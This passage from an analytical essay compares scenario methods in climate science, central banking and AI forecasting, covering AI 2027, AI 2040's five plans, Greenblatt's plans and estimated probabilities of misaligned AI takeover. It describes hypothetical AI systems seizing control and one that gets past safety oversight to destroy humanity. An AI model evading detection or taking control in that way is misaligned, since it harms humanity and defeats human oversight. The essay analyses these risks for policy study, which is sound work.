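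The climate scientist Michael Mann objected the same day in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020). He complained that Hausfather had recently put business-as-usual warming at only 3 °C, when the range usually cited from IPCC projections was 3–5 °C. Gavin Schmidt, in *BAU wow wow* (2020), was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think that would change much of substance.

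Later that year, Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy made the best-known defence of RCP8.5. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the closest match to projected emissions up to 2050 under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on emissions from land use, such as deforestation, and that fossil fuel emissions were heading well below the pathway.

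Even a perfect match up to 2020 would be weak evidence about 2100, because the pathways differ most in the second half of the century. The two sides also wanted to use the scenarios for different things. An engineer designing a sea wall needs to know how bad things could plausibly get, so an unlikely scenario can be very useful. A finance ministry estimating what a carbon tax would achieve needs the likely path without the tax, and using a worst case as the baseline will make the tax look too effective.

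An exaggerated baseline might also discourage people. Scientific American reported that some experts worried unrealistic scenarios could make climate targets seem less achievable than they are.

### What the new climate scenarios changed

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven scenarios for the next IPCC report, which is expected in 2028 or 2029, according to Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios*. None of the seven has emissions as high as SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. Van Vuuren and colleagues judged such emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown too slowly.

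Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran all seven through a simple climate model. The warming figures below are relative to 1850–1900.

| Scenario | Emissions | Median warming in 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, after governments abandon climate policies | 3.3 °C | 2.6–4.4 °C |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then a rapid fall | 2.8 °C | 2.1–4.0 °C |
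| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue unchanged | 2.9 °C | 2.2–3.9 °C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then a gradual fall | 2.3 °C | 1.7–3.3 °C |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 1.8 °C | 1.3–2.7 °C |
| Low-to-Negative | A later start, then large-scale removal of carbon dioxide | 1.7 °C | 1.2–2.5 °C |
| Very Low | As low as plausible | 1.6 °C | 1.1–2.5 °C |

The names now describe emissions, and none of the scenarios assumes a world that never had a climate policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues warn against treating High as business as usual, or even Medium as the most likely scenario.

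The ranges in the last column show how much warming could vary for the same human choices. High and Medium differ by only 0.4 °C at the median, but each has a range at least 1.7 °C wide because scientists don't know exactly how strongly the climate will respond. Governments could keep their policies and still get more warming than the median for a world that abandoned them. AI 2027 gives no range of outcomes for either vote.

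The set also includes scenarios that change course. A world that follows High until mid-century and then cuts emissions sharply ends up about half a degree cooler in 2100 than one that never makes those cuts. Readers can therefore see how much a late decision helps, which is difficult to show in a story that branches only once.

In Hausfather's figures, the estimated benefit of strict climate policy depends heavily on the baseline. SSP5-8.5, the old worst case, leads to 4.7 °C of warming in the same climate model. The Very Low scenario avoids 3.1 °C compared with SSP5-8.5, but only 1.3 °C compared with the policies of 2025. Treating SSP5-8.5 as the default therefore more than doubles the estimated benefit. A reader of AI 2027 who assumes that continuing will certainly lead to extinction exaggerates the benefit of slowing down in the same way.

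A poor baseline also makes it hard to judge progress. Hausfather estimates that SSP5-8.5 is roughly 1.7 °C warmer than the path implied by today's policies, and that progress in cutting emissions accounts for about 0.7 °C of the difference. The rest arises because the old worst case was never very likely.

The highest scenario in the new set is less alarming than its predecessor, but warming could still exceed 4 °C by 2100, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*. In May 2026, however, the American president posted that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026, *On the death of RCP8.5*). RCP8.5 was not a prediction, but people had called it business as usual for years, which made the accusation easier to believe. A similar attack on AI 2027 would be more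 justified, because the scenario does present its race ending as what seemed most likely.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

Climate researchers have argued for a quarter of a century about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000, the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. Its 2001 report projected warming of 1.4–5.8 °C by 2100, again without probabilities. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in Nature that policymakers need to know how likely dangerous warming is. He argued that if the experts wouldn't estimate the probabilities, users would supply their own.

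Those users could reach very different estimates from the same evidence. A reader who spreads probability evenly over the range from 1.4 °C to 5.8 °C gives warming above 4.5 °C a 30% chance. A reader who assumes that the middle of the range is most likely, and that the probability falls steadily to zero at each end, gives it 17%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in the same journal that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. But emissions depend on political and economic choices that people have not yet made, and nobody can repeat the century to count how often each result occurs. The two feared that assigning probabilities to scenarios would replace acknowledged uncertainty with spurious expert opinion.

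Schneider was probably right that readers would make up their own probabilities, since people in the experiments described earlier tended to give each outcome an equal share. Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no track record could confirm the experts' numbers, but leaving those numbers out doesn't stop readers from inventing worse ones.

Scenario developers can describe likelihood without giving exact probabilities. Van Vuuren and colleagues still give no probabilities, because calculating them takes subjective judgments on which researchers disagree. But they do say that every scenario has a non-negligible chance of occurring. They also expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between, which rules out treating them all as equally likely.

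Another option is to estimate probabilities separately for each policy. Much of Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is to predicting what governments will choose. An adviser can avoid this by estimating the chance of dangerous warming if a government adopts a carbon tax and the chance if it doesn't. For AI 2027, this would mean publishing the probability of catastrophe for each way the committee could vote, without predicting the vote.

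### The Bernanke review

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate. For years it explained its decisions mostly through one central forecast and fan charts, whose shaded bands show how likely inflation is to fall within different ranges. After unusually large forecast errors during the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

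Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's central forecast rested on assumptions that its Monetary Policy Committee didn't necessarily believe. In August 2022, for example, the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession. By convention, the forecast assumed no further government help with energy bills, although most people expected some. Anyone who missed that assumption could mistake the forecast for what the committee actually expected.

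He also pointed out that a single forecast can't explain a policy choice, because it doesn't show what a different interest rate would do. He recommended that the committee regularly examine alternative scenarios and publish a few of them beside the central forecast. He thought a reasonable start would be at least one alternative path for interest rates and one or two scenarios about particular risks, plus another to test a key assumption when needed. He warned that too many scenarios could confuse the public. He also wanted to abolish the fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and attracted little attention.

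A scenario with a different interest rate would keep the other assumptions the same, so the gap between it and the central forecast would show the effect of the policy. The endings of AI 2027 can't be compared this way because they differ in much more than the vote.

### Three scenarios without a central forecast

The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review, and two years later it went further than Bernanke had advised. After war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices, the Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Energy prices fell back as financial markets expected in Scenario A, stayed higher for longer in Scenario B, and rose sharply and remained high in Scenario C. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in A and B, and at over 6% in C.

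The committee voted 8–1 to keep the interest rate at 3.75%, after weighing the harm of doing too little if inflation became entrenched against the harm of weakening the economy unnecessarily. It did not act on a single scenario, so its decision resembles a search for a robust policy more than a choice between endings. The decision was also easier than the one in AI 2027, because the committee could change the rate at its next meeting.

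In a speech that June, *Central reservations*, committee member Alan Taylor (2026) said that scenarios can't replace a view of what is most likely, and that if a central bank offers no such view, others will supply one. He cited a warning by Charles Goodhart, a former member, that an odd number of scenarios can be unfortunate if people assume the middle one is the central case.

Taylor described scenarios A and B as fairly close to the middle of the likely range. Bank staff had set the energy prices in C at roughly the 95th percentile of market expectations, so prices at least that high had about a 5% chance. Someone who gave the three scenarios equal shares would put C at 33%. Even the moderate drift toward equal shares used in earlier examples (w = 0.3) would lead someone who believed 5% to answer 13.5%. Taylor suggested publishing some guidance on probabilities with the scenarios.

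He also showed what the three scenarios had left out. They varied the size of the energy shock together with the strength of its second-round effects, which occur when higher energy bills raise wages and then prices generally. With three levels of each, there are nine combinations.

| Energy prices | No second-round effects | Moderate effects | Strong effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back | Scenario A | Not published | Not published |
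| Stay higher for longer | Not published | Scenario B | Not published |
| Rise sharply and stay high | Not published | Not published | Scenario C |

The Bank had published only the diagonal, so readers couldn't tell how much of the difference between A and C came from energy and how much from wages. AI 2027 has the same gap on a smaller scale, since it covers only two of the four combinations of vote and outcome. Taylor acknowledged that the diagonal might be realistic, since a larger energy shock could cause stronger second-round effects. For AI 2027, the equivalent claim is that the vote largely determines the outcome, and readers would need evidence for that.

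In Taylor's plot of all nine paths, the strength of second-round effects made little difference to inflation in the first year but much more in the second and third. Early inflation figures would therefore not show how strong those effects were. Similarly, the early pace of AI progress is poor evidence about which ending of AI 2027 to expect.

The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report July 2026* brought back a central projection and kept scenarios alongside it, which is close to Bernanke's original advice. Similarly, the Bank for International Settlements' *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* finds that more central banks now publish their own interest-rate projections, often with alternative scenarios.

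### How the public and markets respond

No experiment seems to have tested how people interpret a central bank's scenarios. The nearest evidence concerns fan charts. In *Anchors aweigh?*, McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026) showed several kinds of inflation chart to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. One chart had a single forecast line and no information about uncertainty. About half of the public participants correctly said they couldn't tell how uncertain that forecast was, but the other half thought it showed little uncertainty.

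The researchers then showed 1,600 people a central bank's inflation forecast as either a single line or a fan chart, asked for their own forecasts, and showed them that the bank had been wrong. At first, people who saw the single line made forecasts slightly closer to the bank's. After a large error, people's forecasts moved away from the bank's, but less so among those who had seen a fan chart. Fan charts also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation is.

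In an earlier laboratory experiment, however, Rholes and Petersen (2020) found that adding a range to a central bank's projection led to larger forecast errors and made the bank less credible. The results are consistent if showing uncertainty reduces influence at first but protects credibility after a mistake. The same may apply to AI 2027, whose title names a single year. A range of dates on the front page might have attracted less attention in 2025 but also fewer complaints later.

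There is little evidence of how the Bank's scenarios have been used in practice. In May 2026, the financial news site investingLive (2026) described Scenarios A, B and C as mild, moderate and severe. It also reported committee member Swati Dhingra's remark that interest rates seemed high enough if Scenario B occurred. Her remark was sensible and conditional, but a hurried reader could mistake B for the Bank's forecast.

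Market prices don't settle the question either. Peel Hunt's *Bank of England scenarios from the April Monetary Policy Report* (2026) notes that traders cut the probability of a June rate rise from 70% to about 60% after the April meeting. They were reacting to the vote and the committee's other statements as well as to the scenarios.

### What carries over to AI

The advice about presentation is the easiest to apply to AI scenarios, because it depends more on readers than on the subject and doesn't require a reliable model of superintelligence. Writers can say whether a scenario is a stress test or a likely path, give middle outcomes as much space as the extremes in charts and summaries, and show a range of results for each decision.

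The methods behind the numbers carry over to AI scenarios much less well. Climate scientists measure emissions and temperatures every year, and their models are based on well-tested physics. The Bank forecasts inflation every quarter and later compares each forecast with what happened. Taylor cites a Bank evaluation that found that unexpected energy prices and other global factors explained much of its largest recent error, at the end of 2022. Nobody can check the endings of AI 2027 against real outcomes, because no company has yet voted on whether to keep using a misaligned system on the verge of superintelligence.

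Researchers were slow to correct scenarios even where they had good data. RCP8.5 dates from 2011, and by 2017 critics were questioning how much coal use it assumed, but its successor remained in the main scenario set until 2026. AI 2027 goes from the first weak agents to superintelligence in less than three years. If events move nearly that fast, a misleading pair of scenarios could shape policy decisions before anyone has time to replace it.

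AI researchers could still build a smaller record. Companies regularly decide whether to keep using a model after a worrying test result or withdraw it for further checks. Before each decision, forecasters could publish the probability of a serious incident under each choice. Only the forecasts for the choices companies made could be checked, but over dozens of cases researchers could see whether those probabilities were roughly right. This would test the link between decisions and outcomes, though only for systems that people can still switch off.

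## AI scenarios with more than two branches

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its *AI 2027* scenario with *AI 2040*, which splits into five plans instead of two endings. A supplement estimates how likely each plan is and how well it would turn out. Other researchers, a think tank and the British government have also written sets of scenarios with more than two branches. These sets include options that *AI 2027* leaves out. The estimates for *AI 2040* also suggest that the central vote in *AI 2027* matters much less than its two endings imply. Short accounts of *AI 2040* still tended to reduce the five plans to one or two.

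### Five plans for 2029

In AI 2040, superintelligence would arrive around 2030 if governments did nothing. AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president has to choose among five policies. Hamamoto (2026) describes all five in *What Is AI 2040*, a guide for business executives.

In Plan A, the United States proposes a verified slowdown and China accepts, although neither trusts the other. In the first year, the owners of large data centres declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Companies stop training new models but keep running existing ones. Research restarts in 2030 under a rule that companies must publish almost all of it, which lets dozens of firms in many countries catch up. In 2035 AI equals the best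 human experts in every field, and the participating countries pause again to work on alignment. In 2040 they cautiously resume development towards superintelligence.

Plan B is to fight China. The president merges the main American AI companies' staff, computing power and algorithms into one project under presidential control, and America sabotages China to gain time for safety work. Cyberattacks lead to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president faces pressure either to hand control to the AIs or to escalate towards war.

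Plan C is to "burn the lead", meaning the leading company uses part of its head start to work on safety. The president first looks for an international deal, but China wants to verify American compliance and America won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company grudgingly pauses until its competitors catch up, and then research speeds up again. Plan D is the race, in which AI makes research 5 times faster than today in early 2030 and 10,000 times faster a year later, when superintelligence arrives.

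In Plan S, America and China agree on a worldwide AI moratorium. Existing models keep running, but research into better algorithms becomes illegal, and progress slows to a tenth of its earlier speed or less.

AI 2027 was a forecast, but the AI Futures Project calls Plan A "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". The project recommends that governments adopt the plan and predicts what would happen if they did. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander explains that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when that suits them.

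AI 2040 covers its five plans too unevenly for readers to compare them in equal depth. Plan A has a year-by-year story with more than a dozen supplements, while the others are sketches. Plans C and D stop partway and refer readers to the slowdown and race endings of AI 2027, respectively.

### What the authors think would happen

Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, compared the plans in the supplement. Hamamoto reports his median estimates, which assume that the country attempts each plan from early 2029. "Misaligned takeover" means that AIs with unintended goals seize control. The last column gives the range of five authors' estimates of how likely each plan is to happen.

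| Plan | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Plan C+ appears only in the supplement, which splits it off from Plan C. Plan S has no outcome estimates, and its likelihood is included in an "other" category. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

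Each of the five authors rates Plan D most likely, but only Larsen gives it as much as 50%, and Lifland gives it just 25%.

Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives a different range, a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it". The looser wording could explain the higher figures. They also report that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A. In the supplement, individual authors put the chance of avoiding takeover under Plan A at 70–81%, which implies a 19–30% risk of takeover. This is compatible with Kokotajlo's 15% if some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe, but the difference could also just reflect how rough these estimates are.

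The supplement also estimates the risk after each choice, which AI 2027 did not do. Plan D closely resembles the race ending. The slowdown ending is somewhere between Plans C and C+, because the pause is short but the president intervenes. Lifland estimates the risk of misaligned takeover at 75% under Plan D and 55–60% under C+ or C. By these estimates, a misaligned takeover is still more likely than not after the slowdown, and the slowdown cuts the risk by 15 to 20 percentage points, whereas the two endings suggest a cut of 100.

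Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree more about the danger than about how much a slowdown would reduce it. Kokotajlo puts the risk of takeover at about 90% under Plan D and 70% under Plan C, while Greenblatt puts it at 45% and 20%. Their estimates differ by 45 points for Plan D and 50 for Plan C, but by only 5 points for the benefit of switching from D to C. This comparison is approximate because the Plan C figures come from the scenario and the Plan D figures from the supplement, which may define the plans differently. Lifland gives Plan C about even odds of takeover in one and 60% in the other.

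The estimates also allow for outcomes between a takeover and a great future. If every great future requires people to avoid a takeover, Plan A has a 30% chance of such an outcome (a 72% chance of avoiding takeover minus a 42% chance of a great future), and Plan D has a 15% chance. The comparison does not divide these outcomes into, say, dictatorship, war and ordinary muddle. They can affect which plan looks better. Plan B has a 50% chance of avoiding takeover, compared with 45% for C+, but both have the same chance of a great future. An official would therefore prefer Plan B's sabotage when considering only takeover, but would have no reason to when considering only great futures.

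### Missing branches

Five plans still leave out some options. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post complained that an obvious one was missing, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. The commenter thought this would be popular with voters who dislike the companies, and that the government already has the legal power to do it. Plan B includes something close to a takeover, but only alongside sabotage of China. None of the five plans combines public control of AI with a treaty.

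Each of the five branches is named after an American policy, though two need China's agreement. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi discusses the argument that China would never accept a deal that keeps it behind America, and that America would insist on staying ahead. He thinks finding terms both could accept would be difficult at best, but notes that many deals looked impossible until countries signed them. If America proposed Plan A and China refused, the president would have to fall back on another plan, and the value of the offer would depend partly on which one.

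One plan could also be a step towards another, although presenting them as a single choice in 2029 makes them look like rival policies. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it could produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. That approach would begin like C+ and turn into Plan A.

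Even the choice between Plans A and S is less settled than the paper's title suggests. The paper is sympathetic to a shutdown and says it might be better than Plan A. It recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a shutdown to collapse within about a decade into another race, with less safety research done in the meantime. Someone who expects an international ban to last longer could accept most of the paper's argument and still prefer Plan S.

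### Greenblatt's earlier plans

Greenblatt (2025) published his own lettered plans, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, nine months before AI 2040 came out. He ordered them by how much political will each requires, and thus how much time each would allow for safety work.

| Plan | Political support | Time or effort for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
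| B | The American government secures a lead | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company is willing to use its lead | 2–9 months |
| D | Very little | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power |
| E | Almost none | Almost no dedicated effort |

He put the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These plans lie on a single scale, so moving toward Plan A is always an improvement when possible. AI 2040's plans also differ in kind. For example, sabotage and a treaty can both buy time, but sabotage also makes war more likely.

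The two sets lead to different advice, although Greenblatt worked on both. In 2025 he concluded that most effort should go into improving Plans C and D, and that people working in AI companies were especially important. AI 2040 recommends Plan A. The advice differs partly because AI 2040 is about what governments should do, while Greenblatt's 2025 conclusions were about where people worried about AI should spend their time.

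Even if Plan A is by far the best plan, a particular person might do more good by working on something else. Suppose, as an invented example, that a year of campaigning would shift one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A. Lifland estimates that the chance of avoiding a takeover is 47 points higher under Plan A than under Plan D, so the campaign would raise the overall chance by 0.47 points. Suppose the same people could instead work inside AI companies and raise the chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D from 25% to 27%. If Plan D has a 30% chance of happening, that work would raise the overall chance by 0.6 points.

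### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project wrote Plan A as a story partly to test the plan. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) argues that many proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible scenario in which they make the world better. If the writer cannot explain how one step leads to the next, the proposal probably has a weakness that would be hard to see in an abstract argument. Kokotajlo also said on a Lawfare podcast that plans often turn out to be unworkable when people think through what it would take to implement them.

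The AI Futures Project suggests that such tests are rare because testing your own proposal may reveal embarrassing problems, and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little advantage in an argument.

Working through a proposal to pause AI development as a scenario reveals risks that aren't obvious from the proposal itself. Suppose governments agree to stop the race, but chip factories keep running, so the world's computing power keeps growing. If the agreement collapses after several years, companies will start racing again with 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before, a danger Kokotajlo describes in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. AI would then improve even faster than it would have without the pause, and people would have less time to notice mistakes.

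AI 2040 tries to solve the problem with what it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and America builds its own in Mongolia, so that each country's computing power is within easy reach of the other's military. If the deal breaks down, both would lose much of the computing power they had added. Thezvi quotes an objection from a reader, Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters agreeing to host thousands of Chinese data centres on the grounds that their country is an easy target. Thezvi thinks voters might accept it if the money were good enough. The disagreement is at least about a specific step, which AI 2040 could replace without giving up the rest of its plan.

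However, writing a success story can't show that success is likely. Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts of Plan A, called it an optimistic forecast and complained that readers can't easily tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Hamamoto reports that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, argued that a scenario fixes its assumptions in place and makes events look more coherent than they are. Larsen replied to Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones, though this helps only readers who open it.

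Safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's related first reaction was that too many unlikely things had to go right. He then decided that this showed how hard the problem was, not that the plan was bad. thezvi defends the scenario by arguing that any detailed future, including the real one, contains many unlikely events. He is right that the low probability of the exact story is weak evidence against the plan. The plan's merit depends on how many of the events are essential and what happens if one of them fails.

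Suppose a plan has ten essential steps, each with an 80% chance of success if the earlier ones have worked. The whole plan has an 11% chance of success. If every step also has a fallback that works half the time, each step's chance rises to 90% and the plan's rises to 35%. A scenario in which every step works without its fallback would be the same for both plans.

Writers could therefore learn more by also describing how an adopted plan goes wrong. AI 2040 does some of this by considering aggressive Chinese cheating and regulators who approve a flawed case for a system's safety. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* goes further by arguing for several plans, each covering ways the others could fail. It recommends that AI companies publish what they will do if a step in their main plan fails, and that governments require plans for different speeds of AI progress.

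The day after AI 2040 appeared, Larsen (2026) called for a large set of competing scenarios, some as predictions and others as recommendations, in *Plan A*, a post about further work. He pointed out that no other proposal for handling very rapid AI progress had been worked through publicly in as much depth. A single group would find it hard to write all these scenarios fairly. For example, supporters of a shutdown would probably write a more convincing Plan S than people who expect it to collapse.

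### Scenarios that vary the world

All five of AI 2040's plans are set in a world where superintelligence is possible by about 2030, and they differ in what governments do about it. Many critics reject that premise, so they consider the choice between the plans irrelevant.

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in comments that thezvi reproduces, says he would oppose a plan like Plan A if he were confident that AI would remain a normal technology. He would be much closer to supporting it if he were confident that superintelligence was coming in 2030, but he doesn't know which to expect. Thezvi expects superintelligence, but agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

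Buterin suggested two ways to act without knowing which world we are in. One is to invest in defences useful in either world, such as secure hardware and protection against pandemics. The other is for both sides to agree in advance on events that would make them more open to a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept the deal, since people who expect gradual change don't think the events will happen and people who are worried think they will. Thezvi likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would keep to it, because people have already ignored a long series of supposed red lines.

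*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), presents five scenarios that range from a new AI winter, in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. The scenarios explore effects on economic growth, international politics, security, people's control over their lives and the relationship between citizens and the state. CFG chose them for variety as well as plausibility, and wants policymakers to test policies against all five and look for ones that hold up. CFG says it prioritized scenarios that would be useful for making policy, given how much reports of AI's abilities conflict.

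A common way to build a varied set of scenarios is to cross two uncertain factors. For example, a writer could pair three speeds of AI progress (stalled, steady and explosive) with three kinds of control (a few companies, rival governments and international cooperation) to get nine combinations. The writer might drop four as implausible or uninteresting and develop the other five, each with a good and a bad ending, for a total of ten endings.

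This method makes a writer consider combinations that don't fit a familiar story, such as stalled progress and fierce rivalry between governments. But anything outside the two factors stays the same or changes unnoticed, and dropping combinations can leave the same kind of gap that Alan Taylor found in the Bank of England's three scenarios. Even ten endings could be five two-way splits between good and bad, with no muddled outcome among them.

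In 2023, around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit, the UK Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030 based on five uncertainties: AI's capabilities, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it and how well countries cooperate. In one scenario, AI disappoints its investors and users. In another, companies automate many jobs and face a public backlash. In a third, powerful but unpredictable open-source systems offer large benefits but cause serious harm through accidents and misuse. The office did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Because they stop in 2030, most describe a muddled period and leave open what comes after it.

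| Set | What varies | Probabilities | Muddled outcomes | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | One committee's vote | None for the endings | None | No policy, though it prefers slowing down to racing |
| Greenblatt's plans | Political will and time for safety | Takeover risk under each plan | Not counted separately | Work mainly on Plans C and D |
| AI 2040 | The American response in 2029 | For each plan, and for outcomes under Plans A to D | Part of an unnamed remainder | A verified slowdown |
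| CFG | How AI develops, from a winter to an explosion | Chosen for plausibility and variety | An AI winter could lead to one | Policies that hold up across the set |
| UK Government Office for Science | Five uncertainties | None | Muddled periods up to 2030 | Test policies against every scenario |

Scenario sets that vary the response to AI tend to recommend one of the responses, while sets that vary the world tend to recommend policies that work in many worlds. Each kind covers only half of the decision. An official who reads AI 2040 can learn what a treaty might achieve if superintelligence is close, but not what harm it might do if superintelligence is decades away. CFG's set better shows why a policy must work in both cases, but a list of such policies may not include one strong enough for an intelligence explosion. Thezvi, for example, considers Buterin's defences good ideas that would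 not be enough.

A fuller set of scenarios would show how each plan performs in each world. Five plans and five worlds make 25 combinations, which is too many to write out as stories but few enough to fit in a table.

### What survived in public accounts

AI 2040 had more branches than AI 2027 and published probabilities for most of them. Most people who heard about it would have seen neither the additional branches nor the probabilities. The first report, from Axios, summarized the proposal as an instruction to slow everything down. It mentioned the deal with China, openness about research and the delay until 2040, but none of the alternative plans or probabilities.

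thezvi expected this, and wrote that most people who discussed Plan A would not read it. He listed the five points that he thought would survive. In order, they were that the world should slow down AI, make a deal with China, monitor large concentrations of computing power and threaten to destroy them if the deal fails, and that change would still be extremely fast. All five are about Plan A. He did describe the other plans himself, in about a line each.

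The story's economic growth of about 50% in a single year attracted a lot of attention, as the date had for AI 2027. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, focused on this figure, which he thought belonged in "science fantasy". Thezvi also finds the economic forecasts too optimistic, but he argues that the plan would still make sense if growth were much slower.

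Reducing five plans to one is a different error from treating two endings as the only possible futures. AI 2040 recommends one plan, so a summary of that plan alone still reports its main message. But it leaves out how unlikely the authors consider the plan and how dangerous they think it would still be. The Axios report, for example, does not mention that they expect a race instead, or that Lifland gives even the recommended plan a 28% chance of ending in misaligned takeover.

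Readers who do see the probabilities can misread them. The first version of Hamamoto's guide presented 42% as the team's estimated chance of success. He later corrected this, because the number is one author's estimate of the chance of a great future if America attempts Plan A. With a 3–15% chance that Plan A happens, the chance of both is only about 1–6%. He also corrected his description of Plan S as extreme, after noticing that the authors think it might be better than their own proposal. Hamamoto had read the material closely enough to write a long guide to it, so casual readers are likely to make similar mistakes.

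In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2040, reduces its several plans to two groups. The first, which he calls Plan A, covers Plans A and S and anything else that involves a long global pause. The second, which he calls Plan C, covers Plans B, C+ and C and to some extent D, in which nobody achieves such a pause and responsible companies use whatever lead they have. He thinks people should work hard for the first and prepare for the second as a backup. He objects to campaigners who want safety-minded companies to stop on their own, because stopping alone could ruin the backup for little or no gain.

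Two groups suit this argument fairly well, since it depends mainly on whether a global pause happens. They would be much less useful to a president, because Alexander's second group combines a race, sabotage and domestic regulation, and the chance of avoiding takeover within that group ranges from 25% to 50% on Lifland's estimates. Alexander's use of the letters could also cause confusion, because "Plan A" now has different meanings in AI 2040, Greenblatt's list and Alexander's essay.

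Extra branches may still be useful. These are a handful of accounts, mostly by people who already followed AI closely, and nobody knows how the same readers would have described a version with two plans. Specialists did use the additional options. Soares could say that he preferred Plan S and explain how Plan A might lead to it without first defining either. A journalist can now ask a politician who supports slowing down whether that means Plan C (delaying superintelligence by a few months), Plan A (about ten years) or Plan S (indefinitely).

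## Probability trees and scenario ensembles, and whether they improve decisions

AI 2040 offers readers five plans, but they have to do most of the comparing themselves. Scenario trees and scenario ensembles make that comparison explicit. A scenario tree is a diagram of successive branch points, and it becomes a probability tree if each branch has a probability. Trees are mainly useful for estimating how likely an outcome is. A scenario ensemble is a set of scenarios built to cover many combinations of uncertain factors, and it is mainly useful for finding a policy that does acceptably well when people can't agree on the probabilities.

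### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive powerful AI over the next few thousand years. Each suggests a different policy.

| Survival story | What happens | What it suggests doing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | Reduce lesser harms, such as misinformation |
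| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI | Use AI accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity | Study how to give AI safe goals, and cooperate with AI systems |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity | Build better tools for detecting and disabling dangerous AI |

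These policies can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since preventing any one accident may barely affect the chance of a ban. But someone who puts most of their hope in a ban has reason to plan for how the public will respond to accidents, while someone who hopes for oversight will concentrate on preventing accidents. Both might vote to slow down in AI 2027, so a choice between its two endings would not show that they disagree.

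The paper treats the four stories as layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if all of them fail. The probability of this is:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The paper calculates the risk for several imaginary people, whose estimates for each layer appear below.

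| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

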